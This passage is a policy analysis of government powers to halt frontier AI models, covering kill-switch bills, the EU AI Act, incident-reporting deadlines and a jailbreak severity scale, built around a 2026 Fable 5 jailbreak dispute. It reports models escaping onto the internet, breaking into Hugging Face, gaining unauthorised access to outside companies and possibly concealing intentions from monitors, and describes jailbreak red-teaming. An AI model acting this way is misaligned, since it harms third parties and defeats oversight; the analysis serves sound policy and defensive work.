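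In late November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new members arrive in January. Otherwise the bill lapses and he will have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, since Democrats won both chambers and House Democrats elected him to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November. Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, suggests that Trump may have to reconsider on AI, one of the few subjects on which the parties overlap.

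### Cutting the electricity

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut an AI system's electricity quickly. If the company did not cooperate, the realistic route would be a court order. Officials would first have to find the machines, and on-site backup power might keep them running anyway, as it did at data centres in two recent events when the grid connection failed. Colgan and colleagues regard disconnection from the grid as a weak backstop at best. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it.

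### The European Commission

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's supply, withdraw it from the market or recall it. These measures cover most of what a halt order could do. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026, after Fable 5 went offline.

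The act sets out a slower process than any of the American proposals. An official panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a concrete risk, and the Commission can then evaluate the model itself. Before requesting a measure, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the riskiest models offers commitments during the dialogue, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. A developer in Amodei's position could then have offered a repair on a fixed date and had a written record of the agreement.

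Under Article 93, the Commission can require safety mitigations on grounds of systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, the article requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". The stronger measures have the vaguer test, although EU law's general requirement of proportionality would still limit them.

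The EU's AI Act also applies the procedural rights in the EU's regulation on market surveillance, the policing of products on sale. The authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and give the company at least ten working days to respond before imposing it. In urgent cases, the authority may act first and hear the company as soon as possible afterwards. A dangerous jailbreak would presumably count as urgent, so the ten-day period may matter least in cases like June's. A company can challenge a binding Commission decision in the EU's courts, but filing a challenge does not automatically suspend the decision.

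### California's recommendations

California may legislate before Congress does. On 18 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which asked a state agency for recommendations by 16 November on subjects including a compulsory "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent verification organisation would regularly check that the switch works. The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office.

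*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises their recommendations, published on 18 November. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state would also set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and could cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input.

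Newsom's announcement does not name the official who would give the order, define an emergency or mention an appeal. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the power as covering systems that state officials "deem dangerous". That test is potentially much looser than the four incidents in Lieu's bill, and it could cover a jailbreak.

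None of this is law yet. Newsom leaves office in January, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Congress could also obstruct state legislation. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on frontier AI, would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that offer stronger protections, but Broadband Breakfast reported in late November that no bill text had followed. Lieu says he would reject a bill that bars states from exceeding federal standards. If both his bill and California's pass, a developer could face two governments with separate powers over the same model, and one might clear the model while the other's order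 still applied.

### Who should hold the power

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object that the proposals leave three matters "dangerously unclear": who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off, and when using it would be justified. Lieu's bill is clearer on the first than this criticism suggests, since it names one official, two others to consult, and a court. It is weaker on what an order may turn off, requiring only that the action be proportionate. The bill lists the circumstances that justify an order, but these include any case in which a model conceals an "intention" from a monitor. Researchers disagree about whether models have intentions at all, and a secretary would have to decide the question quickly.

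The sponsors' public case is mostly about urgency. Congressman Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped and observes that a human who did the same would have committed a felony. In November Lieu called the bill "a common sense idea". Urgency is a fair argument for having a switch, but it doesn't explain why the Secretary of Homeland Security should control it, or why the same secretary should hear the first appeal.

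The bill partly answers this with a duty to consult, a report to Congress and review by judges, but the report and the review come after the model is off. Beforehand, the official only has to consult two other members of the same administration, and in June several senior officials had talked to one another before the letter went out. The bill gives no role to CAISI or any outside assessor, though Amodei had asked for third-party assessment and Newsom's order proposed it for checking that a switch works. Neither Congress nor California has yet proposed requiring an independent expert to confirm the danger before an official uses a switch.

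## How warnings reach the government

A government can halt a dangerous model only if somebody tells it about the danger, and the developer is usually the first to know. Legislators write incident-reporting laws to make developers disclose that information. In June, Amazon's chief executive instead warned the Treasury Secretary about the jailbreak. California already had a reporting law in force, but it almost certainly did not require anybody to report it.

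In Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford University argues for reporting so that people can "learn about the technology as it evolves and respond when things go wrong". An office that wants to learn can wait weeks for a full account in a standard format, but an official deciding on a halt order needs a few facts the same day. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals had different and even conflicting designs and goals, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each design is appropriate. The laws passed so far are much better suited to learning than to responding.

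### What developers have to report

In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports about general-purpose models, according to the same paper. California followed that September with SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Two more state laws take effect at the start of 2027: New York's RAISE Act, finalized by the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

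Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives deal with reporting. Nathaniel Moran, the co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) as H.R. 9477 on 25 June, two weeks after the Anthropic order. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sponsored by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, includes reporting in a wider scheme of audits and risk assessments.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as the law firm act legal explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets deadlines in days, but it is voluntary, so developers that haven't signed it are bound only by the Act's wording.

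| Law or bill | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Ordinary deadline | Deadline for imminent danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California (in force) | Theft of or tampering with weights, or loss of control, if it causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police |
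| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same as California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| SB 315, Illinois (from January 2027) | Same as California | State emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| EU AI Act and its code | Serious incidents, including disruption of critical infrastructure, cybersecurity breaches, and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; signatories have 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | None separately; the shortest is 2 days, for critical infrastructure |
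| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | A model trying to evade control; theft or credible attempted theft of weights; dangerous capabilities; some near misses | Secretary of Commerce | 7 days from knowledge or reasonable belief | "Expedited", with no number of hours |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Like the state laws, but theft of weights and loss of control count without any injury | A new Commerce under secretary for AI security | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency |

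The three state laws define a reportable incident in nearly identical words, and every category except deception requires harm to have already occurred. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft in California until it led to a death or an injury.

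An earlier New York State Senate text defined a safety incident more broadly, as one that gives "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have covered many close calls. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought New York's definition into line with California's, which gave developers a single standard to follow but meant the state would not get the early warnings that the earlier text would have provided.

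Moran's bill is the broadest. It covers capabilities as well as events, including any capability that could "materially enable or accelerate offensive cyber operations" against important software on a dangerous scale. It is the only one of the American laws and bills that might have covered the June jailbreak, though Anthropic would have replied that the prompts found only minor, known flaws. According to the bill's press release, carried by Capitol Releases, the United States has "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". That is fair about the federal government, but California does have such a mechanism.

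### The first three days

Suppose a developer learns enough at hour 0 to believe that a reportable incident has happened, and takes all the time the law allows to report it.

By hour 6, no government has received anything. None of the six regimes sets a deadline that short, although Moran's bill would let the Commerce Department set one for imminent or ongoing danger.

California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an immediate risk of death or physical injury. New York and Illinois will do the same from January, and the FRONTIER Act would add another such requirement. But the report need not go to the office that handles AI incidents. A developer in California could tell a police department on the first day and the Office of Emergency Services two weeks later. A fast-moving cyberattack that threatens only money or data would not have to be reported within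 24 hours in any of these places.

More reports are due by the end of day 3. A signatory of the EU code has 48 hours to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and reports under the New York and Illinois laws and the FRONTIER Act are due within 72 hours. At that point, California's ordinary report is not due for another 12 days, and Moran's is not due for another four. The EU code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to another law firm note, BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report, even though it would let an official order a shutdown at once.

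In June, Amazon gave its warning on a Thursday and the order came the next day. Even a report due 72 hours after that Thursday morning would have arrived on Sunday, when both models were already offline.

A report could reach a state office on time but never reach a federal official with the power to act on it. The laws in California and Illinois allow state officials to pass reports to the federal government, and New York's law lets its office share them with other governmental bodies, but none of the three requires it. No state office can currently order a halt under these laws.

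When the reporting period starts also matters. California's 15 days run from "discovering" an incident, which arguably lets a company finish investigating before the period starts. Illinois and both federal bills use "reasonable belief", which starts the period earlier. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that the EU code applies even when a signatory reasonably suspects that its model disrupted critical infrastructure.

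All of these reporting deadlines assume that the developer has noticed an incident. Congressman Ted Lieu recounts that after OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases since April in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. OpenAI's models had been loose on the internet for four days. A one-hour deadline would have made no difference to incidents that nobody at the company had noticed, so a duty to report achieves little unless developers also have a duty to monitor.

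### A short alert, then a report

The state laws require only a brief report. It gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and, in California and New York, whether it involved internal use of the model. An engineer could write that in half an hour, but deciding whether the event meets the legal definition takes days, and lawyers will want to be sure before they put it in writing. A playbook could avoid this delay with a first alert that makes no legal claim.

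The developer might have to send such an alert within two or three hours of its security staff treating something as serious. The alert would name the model and version, describe what somebody saw, say whether the danger is continuing, list what the company has switched off or could switch off, and give the phone number of someone who can answer right away. State reporting forms leave out most of this because their drafters wanted a record for later study. A decision to halt a model probably depends more on whether the danger is continuing than on what caused it.

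The fuller report can then follow the existing laws. The EU code has the most developed sequence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an initial report, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and then a final report within 60 days. The reports include a timeline, the harm and the people affected, the model's role, the corrective measures and a root cause analysis. According to act legal, providers must report what they know and record what information is missing. Moran's bill similarly requires the Commerce Department to design reports for cases where facts are incomplete, and requires developers to supplement their reports as they learn more.

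Researchers have mostly worked on the later, fuller report. Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argued in 2024 for combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Their follow-up work on a mandatory system covers the harm and its severity, technical data about the system, the people and organisations affected, and the circumstances. In 2025 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework with 29 criteria for describing an incident, so that countries can compare their records. The EU wants to align its approach with that framework, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page on draft reporting guidance. The guidance covers a separate reporting duty under Article 73 of the act, which applies to high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring.

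A common format would help a government during an emergency by letting it look up whether something similar had happened before. It would do little to speed up warnings, because twenty-nine criteria are far too many for a company to report on while it is still trying to contain an attack.

Near misses are harder to handle. Safety specialists value them because they are more common than disasters and usually have the same causes. Moran's bill would require a report when harm was likely and only luck prevented it, for example because the user who found a dangerous capability had no wish to use it. That clause would not require a report if the developer's own safeguards stopped the harm. This limits the number of reports, but the government may not hear of cases where only the last of several safeguards held. The EU code includes near-miss data only as background to a serious incident that has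 already happened. A playbook should probably send near misses to a slower, confidential channel, so that officials do not receive them in the same inbox as alerts about a continuing attack.

### Will developers keep quiet?

A developer that has seen officials take a rival's models offline may hesitate to warn the government. It controls most of the evidence, and phrases like "reasonable belief" let it conclude that nothing reportable has happened. Staff might also stop recording problems or looking for them. The power to halt models would then leave officials with less information about when to use it.

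New York's fines for staying silent are small compared with the sales a developer could lose in a halt. They reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and they apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. A two-week halt on all sales would therefore cost even the smallest of these developers about $19 million. Moran's bill is tougher, with fines of up to $2 million for each day a violation continues. Under either law, a developer would also discount the fine by the chance that its silence is never discovered.

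Legislators have also tried to make reporting safer. The three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which protects a company from journalists and competitors but not from the government. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal. Moran's bill offers the strongest protection. Under it, nobody could use a report as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution against the developer that sent it, and no government could use the information to regulate that developer or take enforcement action against it.

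The protection has a large exception, however. It does not limit an agency's use of a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety, and a halt order fits those words well. The developer would be safe from the fine and the lawsuit but not from the shutdown, which it may fear much more. It is hard to see how the drafters could have avoided this, since a warning is useless if officials cannot act on it. But a playbook can promise a milder response to a developer that reports early. For instance, officials could agree to start with the narrowest measure that deals with the danger if the company has reported it promptly and is already containing it.

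Another remedy is to separate the people who receive reports from those who punish. None of these laws and bills does this properly. Illinois sends every report to its Attorney General as well as its emergency agency. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive reports, and they could also sue developers for violating its reporting rules. Moran's bill would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce, who signed the June order, so an Anthropic employee writing one would have good reason to get a lawyer's help with the wording.

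American aviation has tried this separation, with partly encouraging results. In December 1974 an airliner descending towards Dulles airport hit a ridge near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same ground, but the warning never reached the pilots who crashed. The aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme in 1975 and handed it to NASA the following year because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA doesn't use the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes, and it generally waives penalties for inadvertent violations that a pilot reports within ten days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have since sent in well over a million reports.

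Those reports come from individuals, though, and NASA's promise protects a pilot's licence but doesn't protect a manufacturer from having its aircraft grounded. The United States requires manufacturers to report certain defects within 24 hours of determining that they exist, which leaves the company to judge what it has found. Boeing discovered in 2017 that a cockpit alert did not work on most of its 737 MAX aircraft, and it told the FAA more than a year later, after the first of two fatal crashes. Nobody had yet grounded the plane, so fear of a halt order can't fully explain such delays.

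Aviation also has a separate investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board, which finds out why crashes happen and makes recommendations but cannot fine airlines or ground planes. AI has no comparable investigator. Under the EU code, the developer does its own root cause analysis, and the American state laws require officials to "review" reports but don't create an independent body to investigate them.

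The aviation record therefore supports a confidential channel for engineers and testers at AI companies, run by an office with no power over the company. It is much weaker evidence that companies will report more if officials treat their reports gently. The prospect that somebody else will report first may be a better incentive for companies, but it works only if outsiders have somewhere to report. In June Amazon's account reached officials first, and Anthropic had to argue against it. If Anthropic had sent its own short alert, with a plan for a repair, when Amazon told it about the problem, it would at least have been involved in the discussion from the start.

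### Warnings from outsiders

The reporting duties apply only to developers, and only for their own models. Amazon had no duty to tell anyone about a flaw in Anthropic's model, even though it resold that model to its customers. A rival lab, a security researcher or a hospital whose software starts behaving strangely has no duty to report either.

California, New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act provide a form that any member of the public can use. Officials must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Anyone submitting the form must also explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, which, strictly speaking, a researcher who has found a serious jailbreak but harmed nobody cannot do. Moran's bill has no channel for outsiders.

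Europe has built more channels, though mainly for complaints about broken rules. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened on 31 July. It lets companies that build products on another company's model complain that the model's provider has infringed its duties under the AI Act. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* adds that the AI Office has a more secure tool for whistleblowers who work with AI providers. The EU code would better serve a company whose supplier's model has just done something alarming but perhaps not illegal. According to the Future of Life Institute, the code requires signatories to give customers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents to the developer, and to watch news reports, research papers and incident databases for other incidents.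 These warnings still have to pass through the developer before they reach a government.

A playbook could let outsiders report directly to the office that takes developers' alerts, and require someone there to read the reports. Officials would have to consider reporters' motives, because a customer in a billing dispute or a competitor about to launch a product may exaggerate. Amazon, for example, was an investor in Anthropic and also sold rival models. Officials could send the technical details to the developer at once so that it could check them, removing the reporter's name where the reporter needs protection.

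The office should also record the original source of each warning. Otherwise, if several companies pass on the same finding, as may have happened in June, officials could mistake it for several independent findings.

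## What evidence should trigger an order

In June, officials thought Amazon's report proved that Fable 5 was dangerous, while Anthropic thought it described routine security work. They disagreed more about how much the model's actions mattered than about what it had done, and they had no common scale for measuring that. When the models became available again, Anthropic wrote that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

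### What Amazon found

Katie Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, outlined the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Amazon's researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The vulnerabilities Fable 5 identified and its one exploit demonstration came from this test.

Finding a flaw and exploiting it are different skills, and the research group Epoch AI points out that an attacker needs both. Epoch judged the first Mythos model a major advance in exploit development, so the single demonstration was potentially the more worrying part of Amazon's report.

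Anthropic then ran the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic also tested whether eight models not covered by the order against Fable 5 could reproduce the exploit. All eight did, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model.

According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". That phrase is Anthropic's paraphrase of a judgement on the safeguards as a whole, and it doesn't settle how serious Amazon's finding was.

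Moussouris went further than Anthropic and denied that Amazon had bypassed anything. In her view, the model was finding flaws, repairing them and testing the repairs, which is what defenders most need it to do. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that about 100 security professionals had signed an open letter against the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models were good at this work but "not uniquely good". Moussouris acknowledged that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about rival models than about Amazon's finding.

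Anthropic had a stake in the result of its retest, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report can repeat it. The retest shows less than Anthropic claimed. It establishes that other models could produce what Fable 5 produced on those tasks, but because the flaws were known or planted, it is poor evidence of whether the same technique would also get Fable 5 to find flaws that no other model can. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities, but it didn't describe a test on harder targets. Such a test would have addressed the government's worry directly. According to CyberScoop, officials reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too. This is probably true, but it matters only if the jailbreak gives adversaries something they couldn't get elsewhere.

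### Thresholds that officials seem to have used

Unnamed officials and people close to them gave reporters several reasons for the order, and each implies a different threshold.

If a jailbreak by a credible party were enough to trigger an order, it would justify halting nearly every frontier model. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, reports that in April the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute also broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours, according to Anthropic's documentation.

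An administration official suggested another threshold to Axios, saying that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Under that test, the problem is the model's underlying capability, and a jailbreak only makes it urgent. A developer therefore couldn't satisfy the test by repairing its safeguards.

A source familiar with the government's thinking also told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A developer's conduct is relevant to how far officials can rely on the developer, but it is weak evidence of how dangerous a flaw is. An official annoyed with a company can easily confuse the two.

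Any threshold should also apply to every developer. In July the safety group FAR.AI tested four frontier models under identical conditions to find what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each one reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Fable 5 had an extra safeguard by then, so the result doesn't show that the June version was secure. But an office that acted on weak safeguards alone would have acted against other companies first.

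### A scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It borrows the idea from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The grader scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
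| Capability gain | Public tools or weaker models can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

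The sum gives a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. Otherwise graders may raise the sum but not lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if nobody can repair the weakness soon or if another open finding makes it worse.

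*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of the worked examples: a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and help with a textbook database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0. In another example, a jailbreak that found Log4Shell, a flaw in very widely used software, before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. One that finds it today scores nothing, because every scanner already detects it.

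For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It sets no deadline for confirming the severity and doesn't commit to taking the model offline. The example describes a disaster already in progress, and most governments would want to act earlier.

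On this scale the June finding is almost certainly CJS-0. Weaker models could do the same things, so the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't count. Those scores would not have been negligible, because the technique worked on more than one flaw and took little skill with language models, although Amazon's researchers needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. Amazon had reported the finding privately, which keeps discoverability low, but the press described it within three days, which would have put the discoverability score at or near the maximum. A grader who credited Fable 5 with even a slight gain over other models could therefore have reached a noticeably higher level, so the whole rating depends on a comparison made by the company under suspicion.

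### What a developers' scale may understate

The June finding scores zero on the scale, which is unsurprising because Anthropic drafted the scale after the order. The more general problem is who grades the findings. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that developers have a reason to understate severity because they like to advertise that their models withstand outside attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of these companies, and he reports that the companies listen to findings but dispute their severity. The paper supports the CJS scale and also calls for an independent expert to hear appeals, with published statistics on how often a company overrules the expert.

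The moving baseline may also hide a growing danger. As every company's models improve, so does the help that counts as widely available, and a jailbreak that would have been alarming in 2025 could score zero in 2027. If several companies have weak safeguards, each can argue that the others' models offer the same help. Comparing a model with its rivals is still mostly the right way to decide whether to halt it, since a halt achieves little if users can switch to an equally helpful model. But officials also need to know how much help attackers can get from all models together, which a scale for single jailbreaks doesn't measure.

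Capability gain is also hard to measure from a handful of outputs. Under Anthropic's rules for Fable 5, filters should block exploit development, even though professionals do it every day. The filters arguably should have blocked the one demonstration in Amazon's report, but it adds nothing to the score because other models could match it.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* objects that the four criteria leave out where the model is running. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with autonomous access to a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CNAS's rival criteria cover part of this gap by including whether a jailbreak works only for a single exchange or also while the model works independently for long stretches.

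A jailbreak score would be a reasonable basis for an investigation but a poor automatic trigger for a halt. Software security shows the risk of relying on such scores. CVSS scores, which rate the severity of software flaws, don't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attack. According to Resilient Cyber, CISA has replaced federal repair deadlines based on those scores with a broader decision method.

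In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a common scale for rating jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A common scale should make ratings more consistent between companies, but the companies would be setting the standard for their own products.

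### Weighing a halt against a narrower step

Besides severity, officials have to consider how sure they are and what each response would cost. The simple calculation below shows how these factors interact, using invented figures in millions of dollars a day.

Let p be the probability that the flaw is serious. A serious flaw does harm of H = 200 a day. A full halt prevents all the harm but loses C = 30 a day in use of the model. A narrower measure, such as blocking one function, loses only c = 2 a day and prevents a share r = 0.8 of the harm. The expected daily loss, counting both harm and lost use, is pH for doing nothing, C for a full halt, and c + (1 − r)pH for the narrower measure.

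| Probability that the flaw is serious | Do nothing | Narrow measure | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | **4** | 30 |
| 0.5 | 100 | **22** | 30 |
| 0.9 | 180 | 38 | **30** |

The narrow measure has the lowest expected loss when p is 5% or 50%, and the full halt has the lowest when p is 90%. The halt becomes the better choice once p passes (C − c) / ((1 − r)H), which is 70%. Without a narrow measure, officials would have to choose between the halt and doing nothing, and the halt would be better once p passed C/H, or 15%. With these numbers, having a narrow measure ready raises the probability needed to justify a shutdown from 15% to 70%. Officials had no such measure in June, so even a reasonable official might have shut the model down on fairly thin evidence.

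The calculation also suggests choosing the narrow measure while experts argue about p. An official who puts p at 5% and one who puts it at 50% should both choose it, so they needn't settle their disagreement on the first day. Choosing the narrow measure when p is really 90% adds 8 a day to the expected loss, while ordering a halt when p is really 5% adds 26.

This result depends heavily on r, though. If attackers get around the block and it removes only half the harm, the changeover drops to 28%, and a full halt becomes the better choice at p = 0.5. A developer that wants to avoid shutdowns should therefore have test results showing how well its narrower controls work. Those controls also have drawbacks that are easy to miss. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris complained that the filter Anthropic added to satisfy the government was interrupting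 ordinary defensive work.

H should include only harm that a halt would prevent. If eight other models give the same help, H is close to zero, however alarming the output looks. This is the best argument for comparing the model with others before issuing any order.

The rule treats harm as a daily flow that stops when the model stops, but an attacker who already has a working exploit keeps it, and deaths can't be reversed. Officials may be right to accept more disruption to avoid such losses. An average can also obscure a small chance of catastrophe. If H were 2,000 instead of 200, the changeover would fall from 70% to 7%. A halt can do permanent damage too, for example in a hospital that relies on the model, so irreversibility doesn't always favour stopping.

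The least reliable number is p, because nobody has a record of past cases from which to estimate it. In June, each side's estimate would probably have matched its interests. Officials will be blamed for an attack they failed to prevent, while the developer and its customers bear most of the cost of a needless halt. A playbook could at least require the deciding official to write down ranges for p and H and what evidence would change them, so that people who disagree could argue about specific numbers.

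### Who checks the claim, and how fast

In June everyone who examined the evidence had a stake in the dispute or a perceived allegiance. Amazon was both an investor and a competitor, and the NSA had reportedly already wanted export controls. Moussouris has served on government advisory boards and designed Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first programmes that paid outsiders to report flaws, but Anthropic had chosen her. Kahn cites an unnamed source in Axios who said that the administration regarded her as a "radical Democrat" and that consulting her had inflamed the dispute. Her politics have no bearing on whether she read the report correctly, but the reaction to them shows why the two sides should agree on reviewers before they need them.

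CNAS proposes a standing process run by CAISI and the NSA. They would reproduce a reported jailbreak and its variants, test it against models across the industry, rate its severity and match the response to the rating. This is the most complete of the published proposals, and testing variants would have answered the question that Anthropic's retest left open. Its weakness is a lack of independence, since CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the June order. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would instead build an outside clearinghouse, modelled on the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It would be more independent but have less access to intelligence. The two could work together, with government testers doing the urgent checks and an outside expert reviewing their conclusion within a few days.

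If a reporter supplies the exact inputs and outputs, testers can probably tell within hours whether the technique works. Running the same tasks on a few other models might take another day, but searching for dangerous variants is open-ended. Anthropic and the government spent about two weeks reviewing Amazon's evidence, though during that time they were also negotiating and building a new filter.

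Measures could become stronger as the evidence does. A credible but unchecked report might justify blocking one function for a day or two. To extend the block or shut the model down, officials would need either a reproduced result that other available models can't match or solid evidence that someone is using the flaw to do serious harm. If testers can't reproduce the finding in time, the restriction should lapse. Since each side would have to prove what it is best placed to know, the government would have to prove that the danger exists and the developer that its narrower control works.

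### Showing the developer the evidence

A developer needs to see the evidence of a flaw to repair it, and is usually the quickest to notice a mistake in that evidence, such as a tester having used a version of the model that was never public. In June the government had little reason to withhold the main evidence, because Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem. Officials could have attached Amazon's report to the letter.

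Other evidence may be harder to share. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic’s Fable 5* relays a Semafor report that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. Confirmed use by an adversary would be a much better reason to act than anything in Amazon's report, but the evidence for it might come from an intercepted message or an informant, and sharing it could expose the source.

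Officials can usually give the developer the technical facts it needs without revealing how an intelligence agency learned them. Those facts are the model version, the inputs and outputs, and perhaps the accounts or dates involved. Given a time window, the developer's security staff could search their own logs and might confirm or refute the suspicion faster than the agency could. If even those details are too sensitive, the government could show them only to a few employees with security clearances, agreed on in advance. But those employees may not be the ones who can repair the model, and they couldn't tell their colleagues what needed repairing.

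A developer that wants to see the evidence behind an order has limited support in American law. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled on a case brought by Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell its wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. The court held that the government had to give Ralls the unclassified evidence and a chance to rebut it, but did not have to disclose classified material. The ruling rested on Ralls's property rights in the projects, so a company restricted only in whom it may serve abroad would have a weaker claim.

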